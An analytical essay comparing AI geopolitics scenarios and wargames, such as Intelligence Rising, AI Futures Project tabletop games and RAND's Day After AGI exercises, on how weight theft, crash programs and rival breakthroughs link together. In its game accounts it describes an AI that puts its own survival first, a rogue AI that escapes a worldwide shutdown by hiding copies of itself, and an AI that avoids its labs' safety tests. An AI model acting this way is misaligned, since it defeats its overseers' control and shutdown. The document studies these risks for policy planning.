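Some accounts reach a bad future without any of the three shocks. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post, lists several ways AI could turn out badly, including a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems add up and no single event or cause is responsible.

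RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, which differ in whether a single actor leads or several race closely, and in whether AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because something halts its development. The futures are not defined by theft and do not specify the route to each outcome. In one, called Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to keep AI resources from the other and end up with roughly equal AGI anyway.

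| Scenario | Order of events | What links them |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Two thefts, China moves ahead, American crash program | Triggers, helped by the American shutdown of Agent-4 |
| *Situational Awareness* | Threat of theft, government project | Trigger, plus alarm at AI progress |
| Centre for Future Generations, Arms race | American program, Chinese program, theft, China catches up | Triggers |
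| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Bid for dominance, sabotage | The bid makes a breakthrough less likely |
| CNAS | China reaches AGI, American theft | Trigger |
| Anthropic | China catches up gradually, with no theft or crash program | American policy as a common cause |
| Pavel and colleagues | None fixed | Two questions whose answers affect each other |

### Storylines and grids

Treating the three shocks as yes-or-no questions gives eight possible combinations, including a theft without a crash program and the reverse. A storyline covers only one of the eight, and if it includes all three shocks, it also has to put them in one of six orders. A grid can show all eight combinations side by side but not the order of the shocks, because it records only whether each one happens.

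The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from a larger grid of this kind. Its team listed 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most causally independent, which gave 512 combinations when framed as yes-or-no questions. The team discarded combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and reworked these with outside experts. One of the nine questions is close to whether two crash programs are under way at once. It is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched large AI projects, meaning ones worth more than $10 billion or involving nationalisation or far-reaching partnerships with companies. Another is whether the United States is less than a year ahead of China.

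Theft is not one of the nine factors in the grid. The team classed security at AI companies as an "upstream" factor, one that acts mainly by changing the others, for example by letting China catch up quickly with stolen technology. It also ruled out an arms race in any world where AI can't speed up AI research at least threefold, because governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without such gains. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It also makes automated research a precondition for both crash programs, which builds a shared cause into the grid.

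A grid therefore lets shocks vary separately only where its authors already believe they can. The same is true of RAND's futures, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their two questions are "not fully independent". The number of competitors influences who benefits from AGI, and governments' decisions influence that number.

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, groups together several things that affect how easy it is to catch up: espionage, leaked weights, clever training on older chips and imitation of a stronger model. On this view, preventing a theft changes little if the rival can still catch up by imitation.

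The number of scenarios that include an event doesn't show how likely it is. All three shocks occur in one of the Centre for Future Generations' five main scenarios, but that doesn't make the chance one in five. The Centre decided against giving likelihoods and left out some plausible futures to keep the set manageable. Pavel and colleagues deliberately looked for the futures with the largest effects, including improbable ones. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which uses six uncertainties, is also a planning tool rather than a forecast.

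Readers can check a dated storyline more easily than a grid, but a storyline shows only one order of events, even though the author may have thought others nearly as likely.

### Does agreement count as evidence?

*AI 2027*, its 2026 successor and Arms race all have China steal an American model's weights in 2027. *AI 2027* and Arms race also share smaller details. In both, China delays the theft because it expects only one chance, an insider helps, researchers move to a new zone beside a huge power plant, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks. These similarities would be some evidence that the reasoning behind the plot is sound if the scenarios had been written independently.

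But the authors know one another's work well. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the writers of *AI 2027*, advised the Centre for Future Generations on its scenarios. The Centre's team also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*, and used the *AI 2027* estimates of computing power to guide the upper limits of its own projections. The team belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members met regularly to criticise each other's scenarios. The Centre may also have influenced *AI 2027*, because it began work in August 2024, eight months before *AI 2027* appeared.

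The 2026 story is also linked to this group, as its author says Kokotajlo and Lifland were heavily involved in choosing what happens. The AI Futures Project also thanks a "Daan Jujin" in its acknowledgements, almost certainly Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Centre's scenarios.

RAND has ties to the same circle. Jeff Alstott of RAND advised the Centre, and Pavel and colleagues thank him for supporting their study, which cites *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy* as earlier detailed scenarios. Gregory Smith, one of Pavel's co-authors, also wrote up RAND's Two Moonshots exercise with Predd and colleagues, so the ties extend from written scenarios to scripted crisis exercises.

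Consultation can improve a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations at first assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but added a second ending, a tense but lasting standoff, after its reviewers suggested one. An idea that survives such criticism deserves more trust than one that nobody has challenged. But if three scenarios repeat an argument because their authors persuaded one another, the repetition adds no further support. The claim that a thief may get only one good chance, for example, is persuasive because of how companies respond to break-ins, however many scenarios repeat it.

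The 2026 story differs greatly from *AI 2027* in the middle but ends in much the same way, with rival AIs designing a new AI to enforce a treaty. Its author admitted taking that idea from *AI 2027* and couldn't tell whether the similarity reflected "a lack of imagination" or something real about the world.

*Arms race* was written with advice from Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, but the two scenarios differ on the order of events. *Arms race* puts an American crash program first, while in *AI 2027* China goes first. The shared advice didn't settle who starts the race or whether a theft comes before or after a crash program. The scenarios that include a theft agree on a narrower point, that American weights would be valuable to China and that China would try to take them. *Situational Awareness* says much the same. This agreement supports weight theft as a first shock far better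 than it supports any link from the theft to the other shocks.

Repetition can still make the whole sequence feel likely. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Readers may just as easily make the opposite mistake and think a theft is probable because they have read three versions of it.

Kokotajlo wrote that the 2026 story's months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that similar things happen quite often in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises. The exercises aren't a fully independent check on the stories, though, because the same group produces both.

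## Games in which players produce the shocks

Players in an open game compete with each other, so a game partly tests whether the sequence of shocks makes sense to people who didn't write it. In almost all the AI games with published accounts, players steal from one another. What they do next varies widely, and governments mostly take over AI companies near the end, long after the first thefts. The games' rules explain much of this pattern.

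### How Intelligence Rising works

Three researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried out the game in July 2017 as a role-play about AI strategy with no fixed rules. In 2019 a larger group spent five days turning it into a structured game, and in 2020 it moved online because of the pandemic. The 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on ran from September 2020 to July 2024, some online and some in person, and total almost 200 hours of play. The core rules stayed the same throughout. From 2023 some sessions used extra rules about AI policy, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues left those out of their analysis.

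Most games had eight to twelve players, in teams of two or three. The government teams played the United States and China, and the company teams played firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent and Baidu. A turn covers two years. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (armed force) and cyber power (the ability to hack others and keep them out). A team can use its two policy actions to try anything its members think of, from recruiting researchers to blockading an island. The facilitator weighs the scores, and often rolls dice, to decide whether the action works.

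Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances are prerequisites for others. The tree has four levels, and a team that reaches the top can build what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys RTAI rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everybody loses.

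The facilitator also keeps a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10. It falls when nobody fixes the problems that new AI products cause, and when the United States and China commit hostile acts against each other. In a typical game it is down to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

### Theft came early and takeovers came late

Governments did most of the hacking, but companies joined in, and both started in the early turns. China wasn't always the thief; in one game, the American government and Microsoft ran a joint operation against a secret Tencent project. Players also used older methods, such as bribing Chinese citizens who worked at Western labs.

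Thefts late in a game mattered most. Teams built up cyber power as they played, and surprisingly often one side ended up ahead in AI research while the other was ahead in hacking. The side with weaker research then had both a reason to steal and the means. Sometimes the leading lab and its government expected this and pooled their cyber power for defence, but the theft could still succeed on a dice roll.

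A theft that took effect in the final turn immediately changed the race, and players who had led for hours found that their work might have been for nothing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe three reactions. In some games attacks escalated quickly, and in others the two sides began to negotiate. Sometimes nobody responded, and both sides rolled for the safety of their own RTAI. Because the reactions varied this much, a late theft is a poor predictor of how players will respond.

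Several teams often reached RTAI on the same final turn, and most rival breakthroughs were ties of this kind. A tie typically starts when someone publishes a basic research advance. Every team can now build on it, so several secretly put all their research effort into the last step, and the facilitator reveals that they have all reached RTAI together. Each team then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to make the outcome bad for everyone. If two teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system, there would be a 64% chance that both were safe.

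In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. For example, China and Tencent learn from Alphabet's published research, or by hacking, that it is close to RTAI, so they launch a joint operation to halt or steal the project. A few games escalated to nuclear weapons.

Governments were slower to act on AI companies. They usually raced by funding companies or giving them contracts. Mid-game, American companies sometimes formed a joint safety body or a partnership with the government. Full government takeovers came towards the end, mostly in China. American governments very rarely used the Defense Production Act, the law the President relies on in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In the partnerships they formed instead, the companies usually kept the final say over whether to deploy.

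This order counts somewhat against the idea that theft sets off crash programs. Players stole from the first turns, and each turn is two years, so years of game time could pass between the first theft and the first takeover. Takeovers clustered when RTAI was close, which suggests a common cause, since AI becomes more worth stealing and nationalising as it gets more powerful. However, most thefts were secret, and a government can't be alarmed by a theft it doesn't know about, so the games are weaker evidence of what would follow a theft that made the news.

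The link can also run the other way, with a government takeover making a successful theft more likely. In one example, China nationalises Baidu late in a game, and the merger raises China's cyber power enough to give it a decisive advantage.

Nationalisation was not always a crash program. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it gave players their best chance of a good ending, especially when combined with an international agreement, because it left fewer separate teams to coordinate. Even then, someone often broke the agreement.

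### What the rules contribute

The ties are due in large part to the game's two-year turns. Two teams that finish 18 months apart in game time can finish in the same turn, which the game records as a tie. Throughout *AI 2027*, the lead is only a few months, which is too small for such a game to represent. Simultaneous moves also make ties more likely, because no team can see a rival's last push and respond to it before the turn ends.

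Facilitators can also supply the breakthrough themselves, announcing it as an independent discovery if no team has published the advance that the others need. They introduce outside start-ups in the same way. When a team catches up after such an announcement, we learn what the facilitator thought was plausible and very little about the players.

Late theft probably has a larger effect in the game than it would in reality. The standard rules combine researchers, data and chips into one figure for research capacity, so a thief is never short of chips in particular. In *AI 2027*, a chip shortage is the main reason China gains so little from the stolen model. The designers later built a separate mechanism for computing power after a player asked for one.

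An alternative explanation for the attacks and broken promises at the end is that players know the session is about to finish, so they will not have to live with the retaliation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe treaties that players drafted in a hurry and broke in the closing minutes. The rules may also encourage cheating. After a treaty, the facilitator can privately ask each party whether it will comply or defect, which presents cheating as an option to players who might never have thought of it. Usually at least one team with strong research defects.

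Real leaders could behave the same way if they believed that a rival was about to gain permanent control. The facilitators say that running the game has made them much more worried about a war over AI. But we can't tell from the games whether players attacked because they feared domination or because the session was nearly over.

American takeovers are rare partly because the rules make them difficult. A Chinese team can nationalise a company fairly easily, but an American team has to pass extra checks, such as one for opposition in Congress and one that pits its soft power against the company's to represent a legal fight. Companies gain soft power as the game goes on, so an American government that waits until the end faces a stronger opponent. These rules are sensible, but they build in the result that nationalisation is harder in the West.

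All the shocks affect the same stability score. A cyberattack, a blockade and mass unemployment that nobody deals with each lower it, so the players see one worsening crisis even if the events are unrelated.

Two more results follow from deliberate design choices. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments unless the governments act early, and governments did turn out to be slow and reactive. The designers also made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, to give players a sense of how quickly things might move. They were a little dismayed when real progress stayed closer to the game than to their forecasts. Fast progress leaves less time for thefts, breakthroughs and takeovers to happen separately.

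Facilitators sometimes supply the link between two events as well as the events themselves. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In around a third of the most recent games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly for computing power. Rulings like the one in Paris would raise that share.

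Like the thefts, some other behaviour seems to come from the players. The facilitator introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to cooperate, but their players usually sat at one table and planned together. This shows how the players, the great majority of whom came from Europe and North America, imagined China, but it isn't evidence about how Chinese officials and executives would behave.

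In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the chance to delay RTAI because of safety concerns. No team ever took it, even though at least one team had championed AI safety in almost every game. By the last turn it was apparently too late to persuade anyone, but the facilitators did see good endings when players paused earlier, before anyone was close to RTAI.

### Thin records and well-informed players

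The evidence comes from the memories of the three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They shared lessons between sessions, so their impressions aren't independent, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating eleven themes, including espionage and military threats, but they did so for only 17 of the 43 games. Before the study, each facilitator reread the forms from their own games and then separately wrote answers to three questions. A fourth author, who hadn't run any of the games, led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups.

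This is a reasonable way to collect impressions, but it produces phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games" instead of counts. Testing whether theft makes a takeover more likely would require comparing how often takeovers happened in games with an early theft and in games without one. The paper doesn't include those counts, and even if it did, there might be very few games without a theft to compare against.

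The players were an unusual group. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. A further 14 games had at least a couple of people from either group, so at most four had none. All five conference games took place at events of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who work on AI risk. Of the 35 games that weren't fully remote, 34 took place in Europe or the United States and one in Singapore.

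Expertise makes the moves more realistic, since someone who works at an AI company has a better idea of what its managers would do. But because of that expertise, many players already knew the story about races, theft and Taiwan, and may have acted it out. The sample included two sessions for insurance companies, and it would be useful to know whether insurers stole in the game as readily as AI safety students did, but the paper doesn't separate its results by type of group.

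Selection can also make a result stronger. People who worry about AI risk are probably the most likely to delay a dangerous system, so it is more worrying that none of their teams did than it would be with a random group. But they were playing company bosses, and may have been more reckless in those roles than they would be in real life.

### The AI Futures Project starts after the theft

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which the group has run more than 30 times. The earlier runs informed *AI 2027*. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

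The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story. An American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human, and China has stolen its weights. In the story, China has only the previous model, Agent-2, at this point, so the game may start China in a stronger position.

The organisers have therefore decided most of the sequence before play begins. The theft has happened, the American lab has made its breakthrough, and China's crash program has been running for most of a year. The main thing left open is what Washington will do. The group starts here because it regards this as the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It thinks a major government intervention is unlikely any earlier, and doubts that any company's security will keep China out in the near future. Those judgments are defensible, but starting here means that a run can't begin with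 an American crash program that provokes a theft, as happens in the Centre for Future Generations' Arms race.

Starting every run from the same theft makes it possible to see how widely the responses vary. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. In others, governments do very little and leave power with the leading company. An opening theft therefore doesn't always lead to an American crash program. But the exercise can't show whether a crash program would have been less likely without the theft, because every run in this format includes it.

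Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, described in *Clear-Eyed AI* (2025) one run in which he played the AI. A dozen people took part, including a President, a chief of staff and one person who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts.

In *AI 2027*, rapid growth in AI capabilities is the common cause of most of the events, and in the exercise the organisers build the same growth into every run. Any tendency for crises to cluster in the same few months is therefore partly a result of the timetable.

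A dice roll determines the AI's goals. Adler rolled at the start and got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival above the good of humanity if it had to choose. A different roll could have produced a friendly AI and a much better ending, even if the humans had made the same choices.

The facilitator decides the rest. In *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, a player who had tried both this exercise and a similar, much shorter game wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies. The player felt that in both games everything depended on how much time the game master had to make quick calls.

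### One game, link by link

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials. The AI went rogue openly and governments shut it down worldwide, but the players still lost. The table follows the game from start to finish. The last column applies the AI Futures Project's usual rules, and the entries marked "probably" are inferences.

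| Step | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China has already stolen an American model | Organisers, probably, through the standard opening |
| 2 | AI becomes far more capable within months | Organisers, probably, through the *AI 2027* timetable |
| 3 | The AI has dangerous goals | Chance, probably, through dice |
| 4 | The AI openly goes rogue | The player acting as the AI, probably |
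| 5 | Governments agree to unplug the servers everywhere | The other players |
| 6 | The shutdown takes a few months to complete | The facilitator, probably |
| 7 | A very capable AI survives, hidden on a few computers | The AI player, probably, with the facilitator's approval |
| 8 | Humanity has probably lost | The players, who largely agreed on this in a discussion at the end |

Only the link from step 4 to step 5 was clearly the human players' choice. They had a powerful AI, and a rival had a stolen copy if the game used the standard opening. They responded to a crisis by stopping together, whereas governments in many scenarios speed up. But the crisis was a rogue AI, and a theft alone might not have had the same effect.

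The outcome then depended on the delay in step 6. Each of Adler's rounds stood for a few months, about as long as the shutdown took in Washington. If both games used the same rounds, even an immediate decision would have needed about one round to take effect. Closing every large datacenter in the world would arguably take at least that long, but the same players might have won if the facilitator had set the delay at three weeks.

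Step 7 resembles a weight leak, except that the AI got its own copies out. A lab could therefore stop every spy and still lose control of the model. The copy stolen in the opening would have caused a similar problem for the shutdown, since American officials can't unplug a machine in China. Even attempting the shutdown took an international agreement.

The players did not play out the ending, so the defeat is a forecast they reached in conversation. Most of them thought that an AI of that ability, hiding on a few machines, would probably find a way to expand by hacking or manipulating people.

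### A cautious America or a cautious China

The organisers can also change the characters of the governments. One player took part in two variants and got opposite results. In the first, the American government is far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans won easily.

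The AIs easily won the second variant, Optimal China, in which the worried and competent government is in Beijing. That government regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable, while the labs, Europe and the AI safety community behave much as the players expect them to.

The player attributed this to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power, so without a deal it would probably win the race, though with some risk of losing control to its AIs. So when the United States proposes a deal, China will accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, the Chinese team couldn't get economic partners such as Brazil to back a counterproposal, because those countries were afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes the deal, it has little to offer a leading country that doesn't fear its own AIs.

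If this is right, what happens after a theft depends heavily on who runs the leading country. A worried American president might use the theft as a reason for a treaty, while an unworried one might use it as a reason to go faster.

Two sessions can't prove this, and they differed in more than the governments' characters. The AI's goals come from a draw, and in Optimal China the AI wanted a great deal of power, within some ethical limits. The American labs missed the problem because they tested for flagrantly bad behaviour, which the AI avoided. Kokotajlo thought that China could have pushed much harder for a deal early on, but there was little time for that because the organisers had chosen to start the game only about nine months before superintelligence.

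The players of Optimal China produced one link between shocks that hardly depends on the game's rules. Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed datacenters that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, immediately became more valuable, because each month's production was a bigger share of what was left. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's stock in a month, and strikes destroy two-thirds of that stock, the same month's chips add 9%. The strikes gave both countries a stronger reason to fight over the island, and real strikes would do the same.

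## Crisis exercises in which organisers supply the shocks

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, the organisers write the shocks and the players can only react to them, whereas in Intelligence Rising the players decide whether to steal a model. This makes the RAND exercises a fairly good way to find out what American officials and analysts would advise after a shock.

### How a session runs

Each session simulates a meeting of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the committee's members, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A specialist briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss courses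 of action that their fictional staffs have drawn up, and recommend a plan to the President. In the second turn, the specialist returns with more news, usually bad. The facilitator then asks the group to review its earlier advice, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

Anything the scenario leaves out stays as it is today, from national politics to the weak spots in computer networks. Players speak for their department but don't have to imitate its current head. They need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with many different groups. The 52 runs Girven counted in late 2025 totalled more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 people per session.

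Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND's analysts compare the notes from different groups. They look for the judgments that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans that somebody should already have written. They don't estimate how likely the scenario is.

Five exercises are useful here, four from the American series and one from RAND's European arm.

| Exercise | Runs | What the organisers supply | Which of the three shocks this includes |
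|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A $200 billion Chinese program to reach AGI within a year, then an American company's claim to have reached it | Crash program |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A new Chinese AI for cyber operations | Rival breakthrough |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker, then news that rogue AI agents carried it out | None |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic that starts when an AI-generated virus escapes by accident, and a race for similar weapons | None |
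| RAND Europe's exercise | 3 | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model, then an equally capable rival that anyone can download | Rival breakthrough |

### What a written event can show

Two Moonshots links a Chinese crash program to an American breakthrough because RAND's writers put them in consecutive turns. Other writers could have used only one of these shocks or added a weight theft.

The number of times a scenario was run doesn't indicate how likely it is either. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about economic crisis, business and civil society, held between April 2025 and May 2026. RAND ran Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise six times each, but the difference reflects only what RAND wanted to study.

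People treat scenarios as evidence. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to a report that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Lawson sees a pattern familiar from thirty years of cybersecurity debate, in which the news media take the scenario itself as a sign of danger because serious people were worried enough to write it. The same could happen with RAND's exercises, which some serving officials attend. An official who has spent an afternoon in an exercise about a Chinese crash program may find the next rumour of one easier to believe.

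Smith and colleagues at RAND argue, reasonably, that nobody can say exactly how AGI will affect security, so American policy will probably develop in response to crises, and it makes sense to prepare for some of them. This is a reason to run the exercises, but it assumes that shocks prompt government action, so the exercises can't prove that assumption.

The second turn is as fixed as the first. If a group in Two Moonshots recommends talks with Beijing, the American company still announces AGI in the next turn, because nobody adjudicates the group's advice. A full link between two shocks would run from the first event to the officials' recommendation, the President's decision and the other side's response. A Day After exercise stops at the recommendation, and it covers only the American side because nobody plays the Chinese leadership.

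Even for that first part, we would want to know what the same people would have recommended without the shock. RAND could find out by giving half the groups a briefing with the same American company but no Chinese program. Smith and colleagues have proposed a similar change to Robot Insurgency, so that future groups might trace the attack quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those groups with the earlier ones would show how much difference the change makes.

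The number of runs would still limit the result. Even if all six groups in an exercise recommended a crash program, the true share among similar groups, meaning groups of people RAND would invite, could plausibly be as low as 60%.

### Two Moonshots

In both turns, the players had to act on claims they couldn't check. China's twelve-month deadline implies that someone in Beijing thinks AGI is that close. The American company says it has crossed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, but it also wants government support, which is a reason to doubt the claim. The players wanted the government to be able to test such claims for itself.

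Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, as Predd and colleagues report, and some saw a chance to give the labs proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Together, with enough money and exceptional powers, these measures would amount to a crash program, but individually they look more like ordinary industrial policy. Washington was already easing permits for datacenters in 2025, and some players might have recommended the same measures without a shock.

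The company announces a breakthrough in the leading country, as in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain makes its big advances in March. Governments in these stories usually start a crash program because they are losing or think they soon will be. In Two Moonshots, a government could start one because a company on its own side appears to have won and has asked for help. That request makes a crash program plausible even without a theft or a rival's success.

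But the order of the turns makes it hard to say which event influenced the players' response. Every group heard about the Chinese program first and the American claim second, so no group considered the American claim on its own. If already knowing about the $200 billion made the players keener to support the company, the exercise can't separate that effect from the effect of the announcement.

### What split the players

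The sharpest disagreement was about whether being first to AGI brings a lasting advantage. If the first AGI lets its owner do research ten times as fast as before, a rival that reaches the same point six months later is about five years of ordinary research behind, and it never catches up if both continue at the same pace. But if the rival can copy the leader's methods, or the remaining ideas soon run out, the advantage lasts only a few months.

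Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that the government could carry out only by bypassing its normal procedures, which is close to the definition of a crash program. The belief also affected how much risk they would accept, because some measures that would help American AI could make a confrontation with China more likely.

They also disagreed about how much time they had. Some definitions of AGI require only that it match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly it could go on to surpass them. A player using the first kind of definition may think there are months to consult Congress and allies, while one who expects rapid self-improvement may think there are days. Both can use the word AGI throughout the same meeting without noticing that they mean different things.

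They also split over safety. Some wanted above all to stay ahead of China, but those more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

The same news led to two opposite recommendations because players held different beliefs about AGI, which they may well have brought with them. This split matters more than the average response for estimating whether one shock sets off the next. A rival's crash program would probably trigger an American one if officials believed that the first to reach AGI wins for good, but with different officials it might trigger a negotiation. The estimate therefore depends on who holds office, and a scenario that leaves this out implicitly assumes how they would respond.

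Real officials would arguably face more pressure to race than the players did. The press would report the Chinese program, Congress would hold hearings, and no president would want to be the one who lost. The players had no voters or newspapers to deal with, so they may have been freer to recommend talks than a real committee would be. But they also didn't have to find the money for their crash program, which may have made it easier to recommend.

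### The breakthrough first, then the theft

Cyber Surprise begins with a Chinese AI for cyber operations and leaves the later shocks to the players. They reportedly wanted to acquire or disrupt the Chinese system and to build an American equivalent. If so, the rival breakthrough comes first, followed by an attempted theft by the Americans and then a crash program.

This reverses the usual sequence, in which China steals an American model and catches up, but the motive is the same. In *AI 2027* China steals because it is falling behind, and in Cyber Surprise the Americans want to steal because they have discovered that they are behind. Stokes recommended doing something similar at CNAS if China reaches AGI first. Better security at American labs would not prevent this kind of theft.

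Cyber Surprise is better evidence than Two Moonshots that one shock can trigger another, because RAND's writers supply the breakthrough and the players choose the response, whereas the writers of Two Moonshots supply both events. But Cyber Surprise is still only evidence about intentions. It doesn't test whether American intelligence could get into a Chinese lab, and a recommendation to acquire a model could fail, take years, or mean studying a copy to defend against it, which would hardly be a step in a race.

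The three responses also interfere with one another. A theft works best if the owner doesn't notice, and sabotage usually reveals the break-in, so a government that disrupts the Chinese system first will probably find it harder to copy afterwards. A government that copies it first has less need of its own crash program, or at least a head start on one. A real committee would have to choose an order, and its choice would determine whether the breakthrough led to a theft at all.

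The wish to build an equivalent also has an ordinary explanation, because a country that discovers a rival has a powerful new weapon tends to want one too. How much money and haste would go into it is more interesting, since only an exceptional effort would count as a crash program.

### When nobody knows who did it

Scenarios usually tell the reader who stole the weights, but officials may have to respond without knowing. Robot Insurgency shows how this uncertainty affects their advice.

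In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and it is unclear who is responsible. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should move to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

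These responses are incompatible, since the United States can hardly mobilise around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close cooperation on a rogue AI. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and had started taking over factories. All four groups then said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital. A country that had spent that week preparing for war would have found such cooperation very difficult to arrange.

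Stolen weights would raise the same problem in a milder form. In Dean's poll, experts gave roughly even odds that the American government would learn of a theft within a month, and proving who did it is harder than learning of it. If Russia took the weights and Washington blamed China, that mistake could link the theft to an American crash program and Chinese countermeasures.

Two concerns pushed players towards stronger action in the first turn. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favour aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also worried that China or another state would take advantage while the United States was busy, and asked for ways to deter it. The worry about rivals points to a different kind of trigger from those in the written scenarios. A first shock can make a second more likely simply because rivals see an opportunity,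 even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, and players called these no-regret options. They included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating datacenters that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. After a weight theft, the equivalent would be to tighten security at every leading lab before finding out who broke into one.

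In every group, at least some players also argued that the country would need AI-enabled defences, and wanted a plan to keep developing AI during the attack even though AI had caused it. That isn't a crash program, but it suggests that a loss of control might not lead to a general halt like the one in the Washington game, where governments agreed to unplug their servers.

Of the 50 players in the four groups, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former government staff, including senior principals. Eleven of those 17 were in a single group, which had no analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. Agreement across all four groups is still encouraging, but a disagreement between two groups could have several explanations.

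*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten sessions, with 119 participants, of an exercise about what officials do when it is too late for containment. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Part of the disagreement was whether AI only makes existing threats worse or changes them completely.

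Their top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026), the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and participants consistently prioritised resilience through medical countermeasures, threat detection and partnerships with companies.

Officials face a similar choice when weights have spread widely. If a single rival has a stolen copy, they may think a race or a retaliatory attack could restore their position. But if dozens of groups have it, there is no single rival to race, and spending on defence looks more useful. The comparison with a pandemic is loose, since a virus harms everybody and a stolen model may give one country an advantage. Still, it suggests that how far a leak spreads could affect the response as much as how capable the model is.

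### An open rival in Europe

RAND Europe designed a table-top exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members.

In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company would be embarrassing: it would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. State support also gives the government some influence, since a developer that depends on public money and contracts has reason to cooperate. The government needs that influence because it can't reliably test the model and must rely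 on the developer's account of the risks.

In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. The government loses its influence because, although it could still make FlowGPT's developer restrict access, the criminals could switch to the other model and the developer would lose business to the competitor, which hadn't cooperated.

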